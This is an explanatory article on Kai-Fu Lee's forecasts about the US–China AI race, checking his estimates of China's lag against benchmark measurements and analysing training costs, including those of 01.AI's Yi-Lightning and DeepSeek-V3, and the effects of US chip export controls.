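# Kai-Fu Lee on the US–China AI race, export controls and DeepSeek

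## Kai-Fu Lee, his companies and his early forecasts

Kai-Fu Lee is a Taiwanese computer scientist and venture investor whom journalists often ask about the AI rivalry between the United States and China. He made his name in speech recognition. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, he built Sphinx, a system that could recognize continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. After some years at Apple and Silicon Graphics, he moved to Beijing in 1998 as founding director of Microsoft's research lab there. He ran Google China from 2005 to 2009, then left to start a venture capital firm, now called Sinovation Ventures. In March 2023 he founded 01.AI, an AI company whose backers include Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group.

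So Lee knows the field as an insider and has a financial stake in it. An early 2025 profile in The Wire China reported that Sinovation had $3 billion under management and more than 400 companies in its portfolio, with the vast majority of its investments in China. Many of the investors in its funds are Chinese government bodies, including Xiamen's finance bureau, which put in roughly $68 million. Raising money for Chinese AI gives Lee a reason to think well of its prospects, though that doesn't make any given forecast wrong. From 2023 on, he was also competing with the American companies he was assessing.

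### The argument of *AI Superpowers*

Lee's reputation as a forecaster rests on *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*, a bestseller published in September 2018. He based its argument on his view that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on many examples, was AI's one true breakthrough in 60 years, and he saw no second one coming. In *The Four Waves of A.I.* (2018), an essay adapted from the book, he argued that AI had moved from discovery to implementation, and compared the moment to the period when people already had electricity and were learning to cook, light rooms and power trains with it.

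If that is right, a shortage of exceptional researchers is no longer the main constraint. Lee held that a handful of middling engineers with much more data will usually beat a world-class researcher with less, and China had the data. Chandler (2018) explains in *How China’s Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* that China had more than 800 million internet users, who ran more of their daily lives through their phones than Americans did and seemed less worried about trading privacy for convenience.

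Lee's other ingredients were entrepreneurs and the state. Yin's *Book review* (2020) retells the kind of story Lee likes best, about Meituan, a Chinese copy of the American discount site Groupon. Meituan outlasted more than 5,000 companies with the same idea, expanded into much of everyday commerce, and by July 2020 had a market value of $130 billion, against about $500 million for Groupon. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Lee likened its effect to that of President Kennedy's moon-landing speech. His optimism was not unusual at the time. Chinese start-ups received nearly half of the world's AI funding in 2017, more than American ones for the first time.

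Lee told an audience at Stanford Engineering that "Without big breakthroughs, it is hard for the U.S to maintain its lead," which implies that a big breakthrough could preserve that lead. In a passage that Daniel Njoo quotes in reading notes on *AI Superpowers*, Lee described the worst case for China, in which the next breakthrough might happen "within a hermetically sealed corporate environment" outside the country, such as at Google.

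In the book, Lee also sorted AI into four waves. For each, he gave numerical estimates of how capability was divided between the US and China, and forecast the division five years later, in 2023.

| Wave | What it covers | Balance in 2018 | Forecast for 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet AI | Recommendations and advertising that learn from clicks and purchases | 50–50 | 60–40 to China |
| Business AI | Predictions from company records, such as who will repay a loan | 90–10 to the US | 70–30 to the US |
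| Perception AI | Recognition of faces, speech and objects through cameras and sensors | 60–40 to China | 80–20 to China |
| Autonomous AI | Self-driving cars and robots | 90–10 to the US | 50–50 |

Lee gave no weights for the four rows. If they count equally, China's average share rises from 32.5% to 55%. That is consistent with what he told reporters, which was that China would take the lead in five years, according to The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018). He was less careful at NYU Shanghai, where he said China would catch up in all four fields within five years, although his own table still had the United States well ahead in business AI.

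Lee acknowledged one lasting American strength, the country's graduate schools. He said in an interview with the McKinsey Global Institute that no country could easily match them in less than 30 or 40 years, provided that the universities kept their funding and their foreign graduates could get visas.

In a contemporary review, *Review of AI Superpowers*, Preston McAfee, an economist who had worked at Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, recommended Lee's book but disputed its central premise. Lee had argued that the Chinese market is so peculiar that only local companies can prosper in it. McAfee replied that, if so, data about Chinese customers should be nearly useless for selling to anyone else. He also saw no obvious Chinese advantage in payments data, since Visa handles transactions on a scale similar to WeChat Pay and two companies keep most of the Chinese records to themselves. He doubted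 the timetable for self-driving cars as well, because their arrival seemed to be receding. Snow blinded the sensors, and pranksters could fool the software.

### What Lee said from 2019 to 2022

For the next few years Lee talked less about who would win and more about the separation between the two countries' technology industries. Axios' *The future of U.S.-China tech fiefdoms* (2018) reported that he had already told a San Francisco conference that China and the US were "in parallel universes", each with technology giants that would dominate their own part of the world. At an American conference in 2019 he predicted that in about five years roughly half the world would be using mostly American software and the other half mostly Chinese. He didn't think this was good for users.

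Lee also acted on the forecast. Sinovation closed its US office in 2018, which he blamed on tensions between the US and Chinese governments, and in 2021 it sold its whole American portfolio of about 30 start-ups.

His claims about China in this period were scattered. In May 2020 he told Project Syndicate that China might soon lead the world in AI for education, and mentioned that Sinovation had companies in that business. A repost from that November, Lifeboat Foundation's *China Has Caught Up To U.S. In AI* (2020), credits Lee with the claim in its headline, which is weak evidence of his exact words. By July 2021, when Caixin Global (2021) published a speech of his, he had extended his forecast from five years to twenty and widened it to science and technology as a whole, which made it much harder to test. He predicted that AI would make China the leader in advanced manufacturing, and that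 cheap energy and materials would let its supply chain dominate the world.

At a conference covered by Mind Matters (2021), a year before ChatGPT, Lee predicted that software would start treating text as "knowledge and insight" and not merely as data, which he thought would open up many applications. In McKinsey's undated interview *Building an AI-driven company*, he predicted a second golden era of AI investment, driven by systems that learn from raw text without human labels. He anticipated the technology but had not connected it with the question of which country would lead.

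Lee also largely left chips out of his early forecasts. In the book, he listed computing power as one of three things good AI needs, but his argument relied mainly on data, his scorecard has no row for hardware, and the split he forecast in 2019 was in software.

### ChatGPT and the founding of 01.AI

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about ten months before Lee's five years ended. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Wire China a story he called apocryphal, in which a senior Chinese official phones Lee and asks why the Americans came up with ChatGPT if China was going to be the AI superpower.

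Lee's case for China relied on labelled data. In his 2018 essay, he argued that deep learning runs on labelled examples, and that internet users supply the labels for free whenever they click or buy. But in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. This takes text, computing power and people who know how to run enormous training jobs, but not labels of that kind, so hundreds of millions of shoppers paying by phone were not much help.

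Only part of Lee's scorecard can be fairly tested. It has no row for language models, but it would be unfair to mark him down for failing to name a product that hardly anyone foresaw. He never defined what a 60–40 balance measures, so the exact figures can't be checked. It is still possible to check which country leads in each row, by comparing whose companies sell more AI to businesses, use more face recognition, or have more driverless cars on the road. Lee also explained his forecast for driverless cars. He told The Information that China trailed by two to three years but might catch up within five, because American regulators would get caught up in legal and moral questions while Chinese cars were out on the road learning.

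In October 2025 Lee said that the United States would clearly lead in business adoption, which matches the table. He also said that Chinese consumer AI matching or overtaking American consumer AI was "likely to happen". He had earlier expected China to be ahead in internet AI by 2023.

The premise behind the scorecard held up less well than the scorecard itself. Lee said in 2018 that there were no known engineering paths to reasoning, common sense or thinking across domains, and that dozens of big breakthroughs stood in the way. Within five years, a general-purpose product could do all three to a recognisable degree. His worst case, a breakthrough kept inside one company, came partly true. OpenAI kept its best models to itself, but Google researchers had published the design behind them, the transformer, in 2017, before Lee's book came out. The claim that China would lead by 2023 was wrong,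 at least for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day). Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, told The Wire China that the prediction "seems to have been premature".

Lee responded by building a model himself. On a podcast with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, he said he had seen the world dividing into parallel universes and thought someone had to make generative AI for China. Although he had once forecast Chinese leadership in AI, he now thought that without this effort the country's businesses and people would fall far behind, and the work of Deng Xiaoping, who opened up the Chinese economy, could be lost. Lewis also suspected a plainer motive: having announced that China would be the AI superpower, Lee could hardly say "just kidding".

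Within eight months of its founding, 01.AI had a valuation of $1 billion and had released its first model, Yi-34B. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone could download, run and adapt its trained parameters. Lee and most of the press call this "open source". By March 2025 the company had stopped pretraining large models of its own.

### The chip rules, 2022 to 2026

01.AI spent part of its first year stockpiling GPUs, partly with money borrowed from Sinovation. Companies train and run large models on these chips, most of which come from Nvidia. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted the sale of the best ones to China. The US government repeatedly lowered the limit after Nvidia designed chips that fell just under it. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, covers the two most recent changes, when the government began loosening the rules.

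| Date | What the US blocked | What it allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its best AI chips, and advanced chipmaking tools | The A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | The A800 and H800 | The H20, a much weaker chip |
| December 2024 | Advanced memory for AI chips and more chipmaking tools | The H20, still |
| January 2025 | Large chip exports to most other countries, under a rule meant partly to stop Chinese firms from training models abroad | Exports to close allies; the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply |
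| April 2025 | The H20, unless Nvidia obtained a licence | Weaker chips only |
| July 2025 | Nvidia's stronger chips, including the new Blackwell line | The H20 again |
| January 2026 | Blackwell | The H200, Nvidia's second most powerful type, with a 25% tariff and a cap of half the volume sold to American customers |

The table shows the law, not what reached China. As Tuquero notes, US authorities have caught people smuggling the more advanced chips.

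Lee has disliked the controls from the start, partly on principle and partly because they cut 01.AI off from the best hardware. He called making do with Chinese chips "not fun". He told a Singaporean podcaster in Mandarin that the US apparently did not intend to stop suppressing "other countries' technological developments". The Wire China points out that this framing, in which America is holding back the world and not just China, often matches Beijing's.

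### His fear of the race itself

In October 2025 Lee spoke by video link from Beijing to the TED AI conference in San Francisco. By then he no longer described the AI competition as a single race. VentureBeat reported him as saying that the United States was ahead in business software and research ideas, and China in consumer apps and affordable robots. Someone then asked him about the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities.

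Lee said he was "less afraid of AI becoming self-aware" and endangering people in the short term. He worried more that bad people might use AI to do terrible things, and that the race might push developers to work so fast that they shipped products with holes that someone would then exploit. He expected this to end in "some terrible event" that would serve as a wake-up call.

Lee was already calm about self-aware machines in 2018, when he wrote that human-level AI was nowhere near and that the first problem would be lost jobs. His worry about haste requires only that competitors each believe slowing down means losing, however clever the machines become. He entered that competition himself in 2023 out of fear that China would be left behind. He gave no date for the terrible event he predicted and didn't say how bad it would have to be, so it is hard to see what would count against the prediction.

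## Lee's estimates of China's lag, checked against measurements

Since 2024, Lee has estimated in months how far China lags behind the US in AI. The lag is the time between a US model first reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model reaching the same level.

| Date | Occasion | Estimate | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Release of 01.AI's Yi-Large | 6 months | The top Chinese and American models |
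| September 2024 | Investors' forum in Beijing | 6–9 months, or about 15 for weaker models | Chinese language models and their US counterparts |
| October 2024 | Launch of 01.AI's Yi-Lightning | 5 months | One 01.AI model and one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| March 2025 | Reuters interview | 3 months in some core technologies, ahead in some areas | Particular technologies, not whole models |
| November 2025 | Bloomberg interview | 3–6 months | General-purpose models |
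| September 2026 | Bloomberg interview | 6 months | Chinese open-weight models and the best available |
| November 2026 | Fortune interview | 6–12 months | Chinese open-weight models and those of the biggest US AI companies |
| December 2026 | Nikkei interview | 6–12 months | Chinese and US AI performance in general |

Two of these figures are less directly sourced than the others. The May 2024 figure comes from an interviewer's question to Lee that October, printed in TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024), and Lee didn't dispute it. The September 2026 figure comes from a Chinese news site's account of the Bloomberg interview, 凤凰网's *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026). It is also partly a sales pitch, since Lee was arguing that Chinese open models match the best models of six months earlier at a third of the price.

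Lee's estimates have changed more than he remembers. In *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*, a transcript posted by mvark (2025), he put the lag at three to six months and added, "I've been saying this for a year and a half". But 14 months earlier he had told the Beijing forum that the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind, according to NBC New York's *China's AI models lag their U.S. counterparts by 6 to 9 months*. In March 2025 he also told Reuters that six to nine months had been his previous view, in an interview carried in Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder*.

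The increase in late 2026 is harder to attribute to a change in what Lee was estimating. His November figure, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (2026), covers only open-weight models, but he repeated it for Chinese AI as a whole in the Nikkei interview, which 凤凰网科技's *李开复谈中美AI* (2026) summarizes.

### How Lee got to five months

The October 2024 estimate is the easiest to check because Lee showed how he calculated it. OpenAI released the relevant version of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. On 16 October, Lee launched Yi-Lightning, which had reached sixth place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that shows users two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by which answers people prefer. Yi-Lightning ranked above that version of GPT-4o and every other Chinese model. Lee told TMTPost that he could now calculate the lag "with very precise numbers".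 The two dates are 156 days, or about five months, apart.

The arithmetic is right, but the result is an imprecise measure of China's lag. People vote for the answer they like better, which may depend on its tone or layout. Many everyday questions are also too easy to separate a very good model from a slightly better one.

Lee's estimate also depended on which OpenAI model he chose for comparison. Yi-Lightning had caught up with OpenAI's model from May, but that September OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem in written steps before answering. Lee praised o1 at Yi-Lightning's launch and said that many companies in both countries were racing in the same direction. Release dates also leave out whatever a company is using internally and hasn't released, and the lag looks smallest on launch day because it starts growing again afterwards.

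Still, Lee was answering people who thought China was ten or twenty years behind, and his point holds whether the lag was five months or nine.

When the interviewer asked how China could shorten the lag further, Lee declined to predict that it would. He said rivals were training on 100,000 GPUs and 01.AI on 2,000. He called holding the lag at about six months "already a good result" and thought a breakthrough might take an unprecedented algorithm.

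By March 2025, five months later, Lee was putting China's lag at three months. DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 in between, and Lee thought its new approach to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training favours the ones that score well, might be more innovative than American work. His later estimates rose back to six months and then higher, so his cautious answer of October 2024 describes the next two years better than his excited one of March 2025.

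### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured the lag using benchmarks, or standard tests, rather than votes. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the leading US model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time between that date and the day being measured.

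By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and was not passed by a Chinese model until May 2024. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

Epoch's average counts every day, so it includes the long stretches when no Chinese company had matched the newest American model. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model had passed it when Epoch's data ended that December. By Epoch's method, the lag was therefore about seven months in November, when Lee told Bloomberg it was three to six. His March 2025 estimate of three months is lower than any lag Epoch recorded, although he was speaking of particular technologies, which a combined index can't isolate.

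Epoch AI also compared open-weight and closed models over the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. This is a fair proxy for the national comparison, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Open models lagged by four months on average, if an open model counts as having caught up when the older closed model is not significantly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the average lag is six months.

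The average gap in score was 8 points, slightly less than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (November 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Epoch warns that these figures may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed labs don't always release their best models.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has run private tests of this kind. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the American leaders. CAISI (2026) estimated that the next Chinese leader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

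CAISI used a method from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subject areas, and then compared Chinese models with earlier American ones. DeepSeek V4's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

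On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked roughly equal to American models that were only two months old. The scores below, all from CAISI's evaluation, help explain the disagreement.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
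| Moving software to another programming language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |

V4 is about as good as Opus 4.6 on the mathematics and science tests, consistent with DeepSeek's figures, but well behind on the two private tests. CAISI is a US government agency and may not be a neutral judge of Chinese products, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and its finding fits Epoch's warning about private tests.

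### Kimi K3 and the summer of 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few weeks even Lee's lowest estimates looked too high. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 placed above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, the successor to the leaderboard Lee had used. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts the two releases 49 days apart. Lee's October 2024 method would therefore give a lag of seven weeks.

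The size of the lag depends on the test. K3 ranked first in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), so it had no lag on that measure. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, and The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* describes it as far behind on that test.

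Kimi K3 was also well behind the strongest US models at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government evaluators had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest US models reached 28.5. When asked to write working exploits against a browser component, K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. These results are preliminary, come from a small set of tests, and cover only one skill.

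Observers therefore disagreed about the size of the gap. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. His newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, whose new model was part of the story. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Fedasiuk also told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on". The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six, and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practical use.

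Some of the most optimistic figures that year were percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the figure could be correct and still compatible with Lee's estimate of six to 12 months, because a percentage gap in scores doesn't directly measure time. When the best models approach full marks on a test, their scores bunch together, and the last few points may take many months to gain.

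Estimates in months stayed further apart. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month lag, citing Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months as new restrictions slowed Chinese labs. Lee's latest range starts in the middle of these estimates and extends beyond nine months. His range deserves some weight because, as an investor in Chinese AI, he has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is.

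### Following and overtaking

A short lag doesn't mean China is about to take the lead. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who ran Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also reports that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. Executives at the summit estimated that American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times the size of China's.

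Lee's view is closer to Lin's than his reputation suggests. He told Bloomberg in November 2025 that China was unlikely to produce a world-changing technical breakthrough, and a year later he told Fortune that the US was "way ahead" on breakthroughs. A company that quickly learns from others' discoveries can stay six months behind indefinitely.

A six-month lag also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Lee said in September 2026 that AI could handle tasks ten times as long as it could a year earlier. At that rate, a model six months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third as long, and a model a year behind can handle tasks a tenth as long.

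The lag would not necessarily close if the Americans slowed down. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese labs can do with their own talent, data and chips from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). To the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying newer American models, a pause in American releases would slow the Chinese labs too.

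## Cheap training and chip export controls

In autumn 2024 Lee told TMTPost that 01.AI had pretrained Yi-Lightning, the model behind his five-month estimate, on 2,000 GPUs in a month and a half for just over $3 million. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs* quotes him as saying that this shocked his friends in Silicon Valley, since GPT-4 had cost $80–100 million to train.

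Lee thought the result was evidence against the industry's belief in scale. Researchers had found that models improve smoothly as developers train them with more computing power, a pattern known as a scaling law. Lee said he believed in the scaling law, but that "when you do excellent detailed engineering, it is not the case". US export controls are based on the opposite view, that a lab with too few chips can't build the best models.

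### How 01.AI saved computing power

01.AI described its methods that December in the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024). Much of the saving probably comes from a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture of experts divides much of the network into smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then be very large without needing much computation for each token. 01.AI made its experts smaller and used more of them per token, but stopped dividing them further when that began to slow training.

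If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, it overloads some GPUs while others sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty during training:

penalty = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens sent to an expert, P is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α sets the penalty's weight. With two experts and an even split, the part after α is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. If every token goes to one expert, it is 2, so training pushes the router towards an even split. 01.AI found this too restrictive for individual experts. It applied most of the penalty to groups of experts and to partitions within those groups, and gave the penalty on individual experts a thousandth of the weight it gave the one on partitions. This evened out the work and the traffic between GPUs while leaving the router freer to choose between experts.

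01.AI designed part of the model around how its GPUs shared the work, a good example of the collaboration Lee credited between the company's model and infrastructure teams.

01.AI also reduced the memory the model needs. Language models use earlier text through attention layers, which store a record of every token, and with long documents these records fill up a GPU's memory. In Yi-Lightning, three out of four layers use only a recent stretch of text. The remaining layers use the whole text but share their records, which halves the memory they take. 01.AI reports a saving of up to 82.8%. The design would save that much if the recent stretch were a sixteenth of the whole text, because the full layers would need 1/8 of the original memory and the others 3/64, or 17.2% in total.

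The memory saving mainly makes the model cheaper to run. Lee put the running cost at 10 cents per million tokens. 01.AI charged 0.99 yuan, or about 14 cents, which fits his statement that the company wasn't selling at a loss.

01.AI pretrained Yi-Lightning in three stages. It began with varied text, gradually shifted towards better material, and used the best material most heavily in the last eighth of pretraining. It could repeat that last stage for different uses without starting again. For the later training that teaches a model to answer questions, 01.AI had "multiple advanced models", which it didn't name, write many of the sample answers. If they included other companies' models, this was distillation, and those companies had paid for part of what Yi-Lightning learned.

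The technical report doesn't give the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on or the cost, so nobody outside 01.AI can check the $3 million figure directly.

### What the $3 million covers

Lee's $3 million figure is low but not absurd. Running 2,000 GPUs for 45 days takes 2,000 × 45 × 24 = 2.16 million GPU-hours, so each hour would cost about $1.40. Lee also gave a range of $3–4 million for a production run, and the top of that range works out to about $1.85 an hour. Epoch AI puts the usual rental price of an H100 at about $2 an hour.

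Tom's Hardware disputed the numbers, saying that 2,000 H100s would cost $6 million to buy. At the price it gives, $30,000 each, they would cost $60 million. But Lee was counting six weeks' use of the chips, not their purchase. If 01.AI spread $60 million over four years, 45 days would come to about $1.8 million, excluding electricity and other data centre costs.

DeepSeek published a similar figure for its V3 model that December. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the GPU-hours and an assumed price per hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released five months before V3.

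| Model | GPU-hours | Price per GPU-hour | Final-run cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi-Lightning | 2.16 million, from Lee's figures | $1.40, implied | $3 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million | $2, assumed by DeepSeek | $5.576 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 30.84 million | $2, for comparison | About $62 million |

Yi-Lightning appears much cheaper to train than DeepSeek-V3 mostly because its cost is based on a lower price per GPU-hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, Yi-Lightning would have cost $4.3 million.

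An independent estimate also supports V3's figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's design and training text and arrives at about 2.5 million GPU-hours. It concludes that the scaling laws still applied to DeepSeek, which is evidence against Lee's stronger claim, at least for V3. Good engineering gets more out of each GPU-hour, but a lab that then adds more GPU-hours should still get a better model.

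These are all final-run costs, meaning the rental price of the GPU-hours in the one run that produced the released model. They leave out large expenses, including research, failed runs, staff and hardware purchases. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on running its models. For GPT-4.5, one of the models OpenAI was training that year, Epoch assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Those ranges imply a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion, and even the high figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Those spending totals are approximate because Epoch relied on press reports of investor documents that included projections.

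The same goes for DeepSeek. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei cites unconfirmed reports that the company had 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. It had trained V3 on 2,048 chips. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor, and wants stricter controls, but his distinction between the cost of one training run and a company's total spending holds whatever the exact number of chips. Lee's comparison with GPT-4 is fair in this respect if the $80–100 million was also for a single run, but it would be unfair to compare his $3 million with an American company's whole budget.

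### Allowing for 19 months of progress

GPT-4 came out 19 months before Yi-Lightning. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim write that better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Over 19 months, that cuts the computing needed about fivefold (2^(19/8)), so on that trend alone, training a model to match GPT-4 would have cost $15–19 million by October 2024.

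Lin and Heim say that hardware performance per dollar also doubles every two years, which brings the expected saving to about ninefold and the cost to roughly $10 million. Amodei's guess that costs fall fourfold a year gives the same result. Lee's $3 million is about a third of that. His low price per GPU-hour explains part of the remaining gap, and sample answers from other models may explain more.

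Comparing Yi-Lightning with GPT-4 also mixes two generations, since Lee was presenting Yi-Lightning as a match for GPT-4o. Those two models were only two points apart on Chatbot Arena. In 01.AI's own tests, they scored almost the same in mathematics, and GPT-4o led in coding by 90.5% to 83.5%. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's cost, but Epoch estimates that training it took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. If 01.AI did as many calculations per GPU-hour as DeepSeek, GPT-4o needed between four and 22 times as much computing as Yi-Lightning. Ordinary progress in the five months between the two models explains only a factor of about 1.5. So 01.AI seems to have been unusually efficient, perhaps by a factor of three or more, but far less than the factor of 30 that Lee's comparison suggests.

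### What Lee has said about the controls

Lee at first presented the shortage of chips as good for his engineers. "Necessity is the mother of invention," he told Bloomberg in May 2024. But 01.AI had good chips. Rai (2024), in *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'*, reports that the company supplemented its stockpile with more H100s from Alibaba and some slightly weaker H800s. Lee said 01.AI had trained its models on H100s "legally brought into China". Rai doesn't explain how that was possible, given that export controls had already covered the H100 for five months when Lee founded the company.

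Yi-Lightning therefore shows how far a lab can get with a couple of thousand of the best American chips, but it is a poor test of whether Chinese labs can do without them.

In October 2024 Lee told TMTPost that funding and chips would not be a problem for China's six leading AI start-ups, as long as they had the talent and determination to pretrain. Around the same time, he complained that US rules limited 01.AI's access to GPUs. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different goals. He thought a Chinese start-up could train one of the world's ten best models for a few million dollars, but he brought up his rivals' 100,000 GPUs when discussing how to shorten the American lead. He also had a reason to sound confident, because 01.AI planned to start looking for new investors by the end of the year.

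By March 2025, Lee was calling the controls a "double edged sword", Free Malaysia Today reported. He said they caused problems in the short term but had forced Chinese companies to innovate.

In November 2026, Lee gave the export controls less credit. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he said they had shaped the strategy of building competitive models with fewer resources, but called it a misconception that they were the main reason for that strategy. He argued that Chinese companies were naturally more frugal because they had different priorities.

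These statements don't contradict each other outright, since something can force a company to economize without being the main reason it does. Even in 2024, Lee mentioned a second constraint, that investors valued 01.AI lower than its American rivals. But his explanation has shifted from scarcity to business reasons, and the later explanation fits the evidence better.

### Did the controls cause the efficiency?

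Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls pushed Chinese engineers to train models more efficiently, and may have sped up the progress they were supposed to slow. Engineers with almost unlimited computing power have little reason to use it efficiently, but Chinese engineers couldn't get the best chips in such large numbers, so they looked for better methods. The paper also argues that once China can make its own advanced chips, it will still have the habit of using them efficiently. Rakesh Kumar, a professor who wrote a book on the chip industry, says in an interview with Gordon, *'I told you so'* (2026), that the controls also spurred China to build its own chip industry.

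The savings began long before the controls, which weakens the argument about algorithms. Lin and Heim trace the eight-month halving over 12 years, but the first controls on AI chips date from October 2022. American labs, which faced no such limits, were also making smaller and cheaper models. Lin and Heim add that if a shortage of computing drove innovation, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field.

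Amodei makes a similar case about V3. He estimates that it performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was "on-trend at best". He thinks DeepSeek's engineers were very good and that the controls were not the main reason they innovated. Lee reached a similar conclusion about Chinese companies in general, but he and Amodei disagree about whether the controls are a good idea.

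The controls may still have influenced particular inventions. 01.AI designed its partitions to reduce uneven traffic between GPUs, which does more harm when the links between them are slow, as they are on the H800. The size of this effect is guesswork because nobody can observe how the same engineers would have worked with unlimited H100s.

### Does efficiency make up for missing chips?

Even if the controls made Chinese labs more efficient, the United States could keep its lead, because American labs can use the same methods on more chips. Amodei illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so doubling the budget adds about six. A method that doubles efficiency has the same effect, adding about six points for both the $10 million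 lab and the $100 million lab and leaving the gap between them at 20 points.

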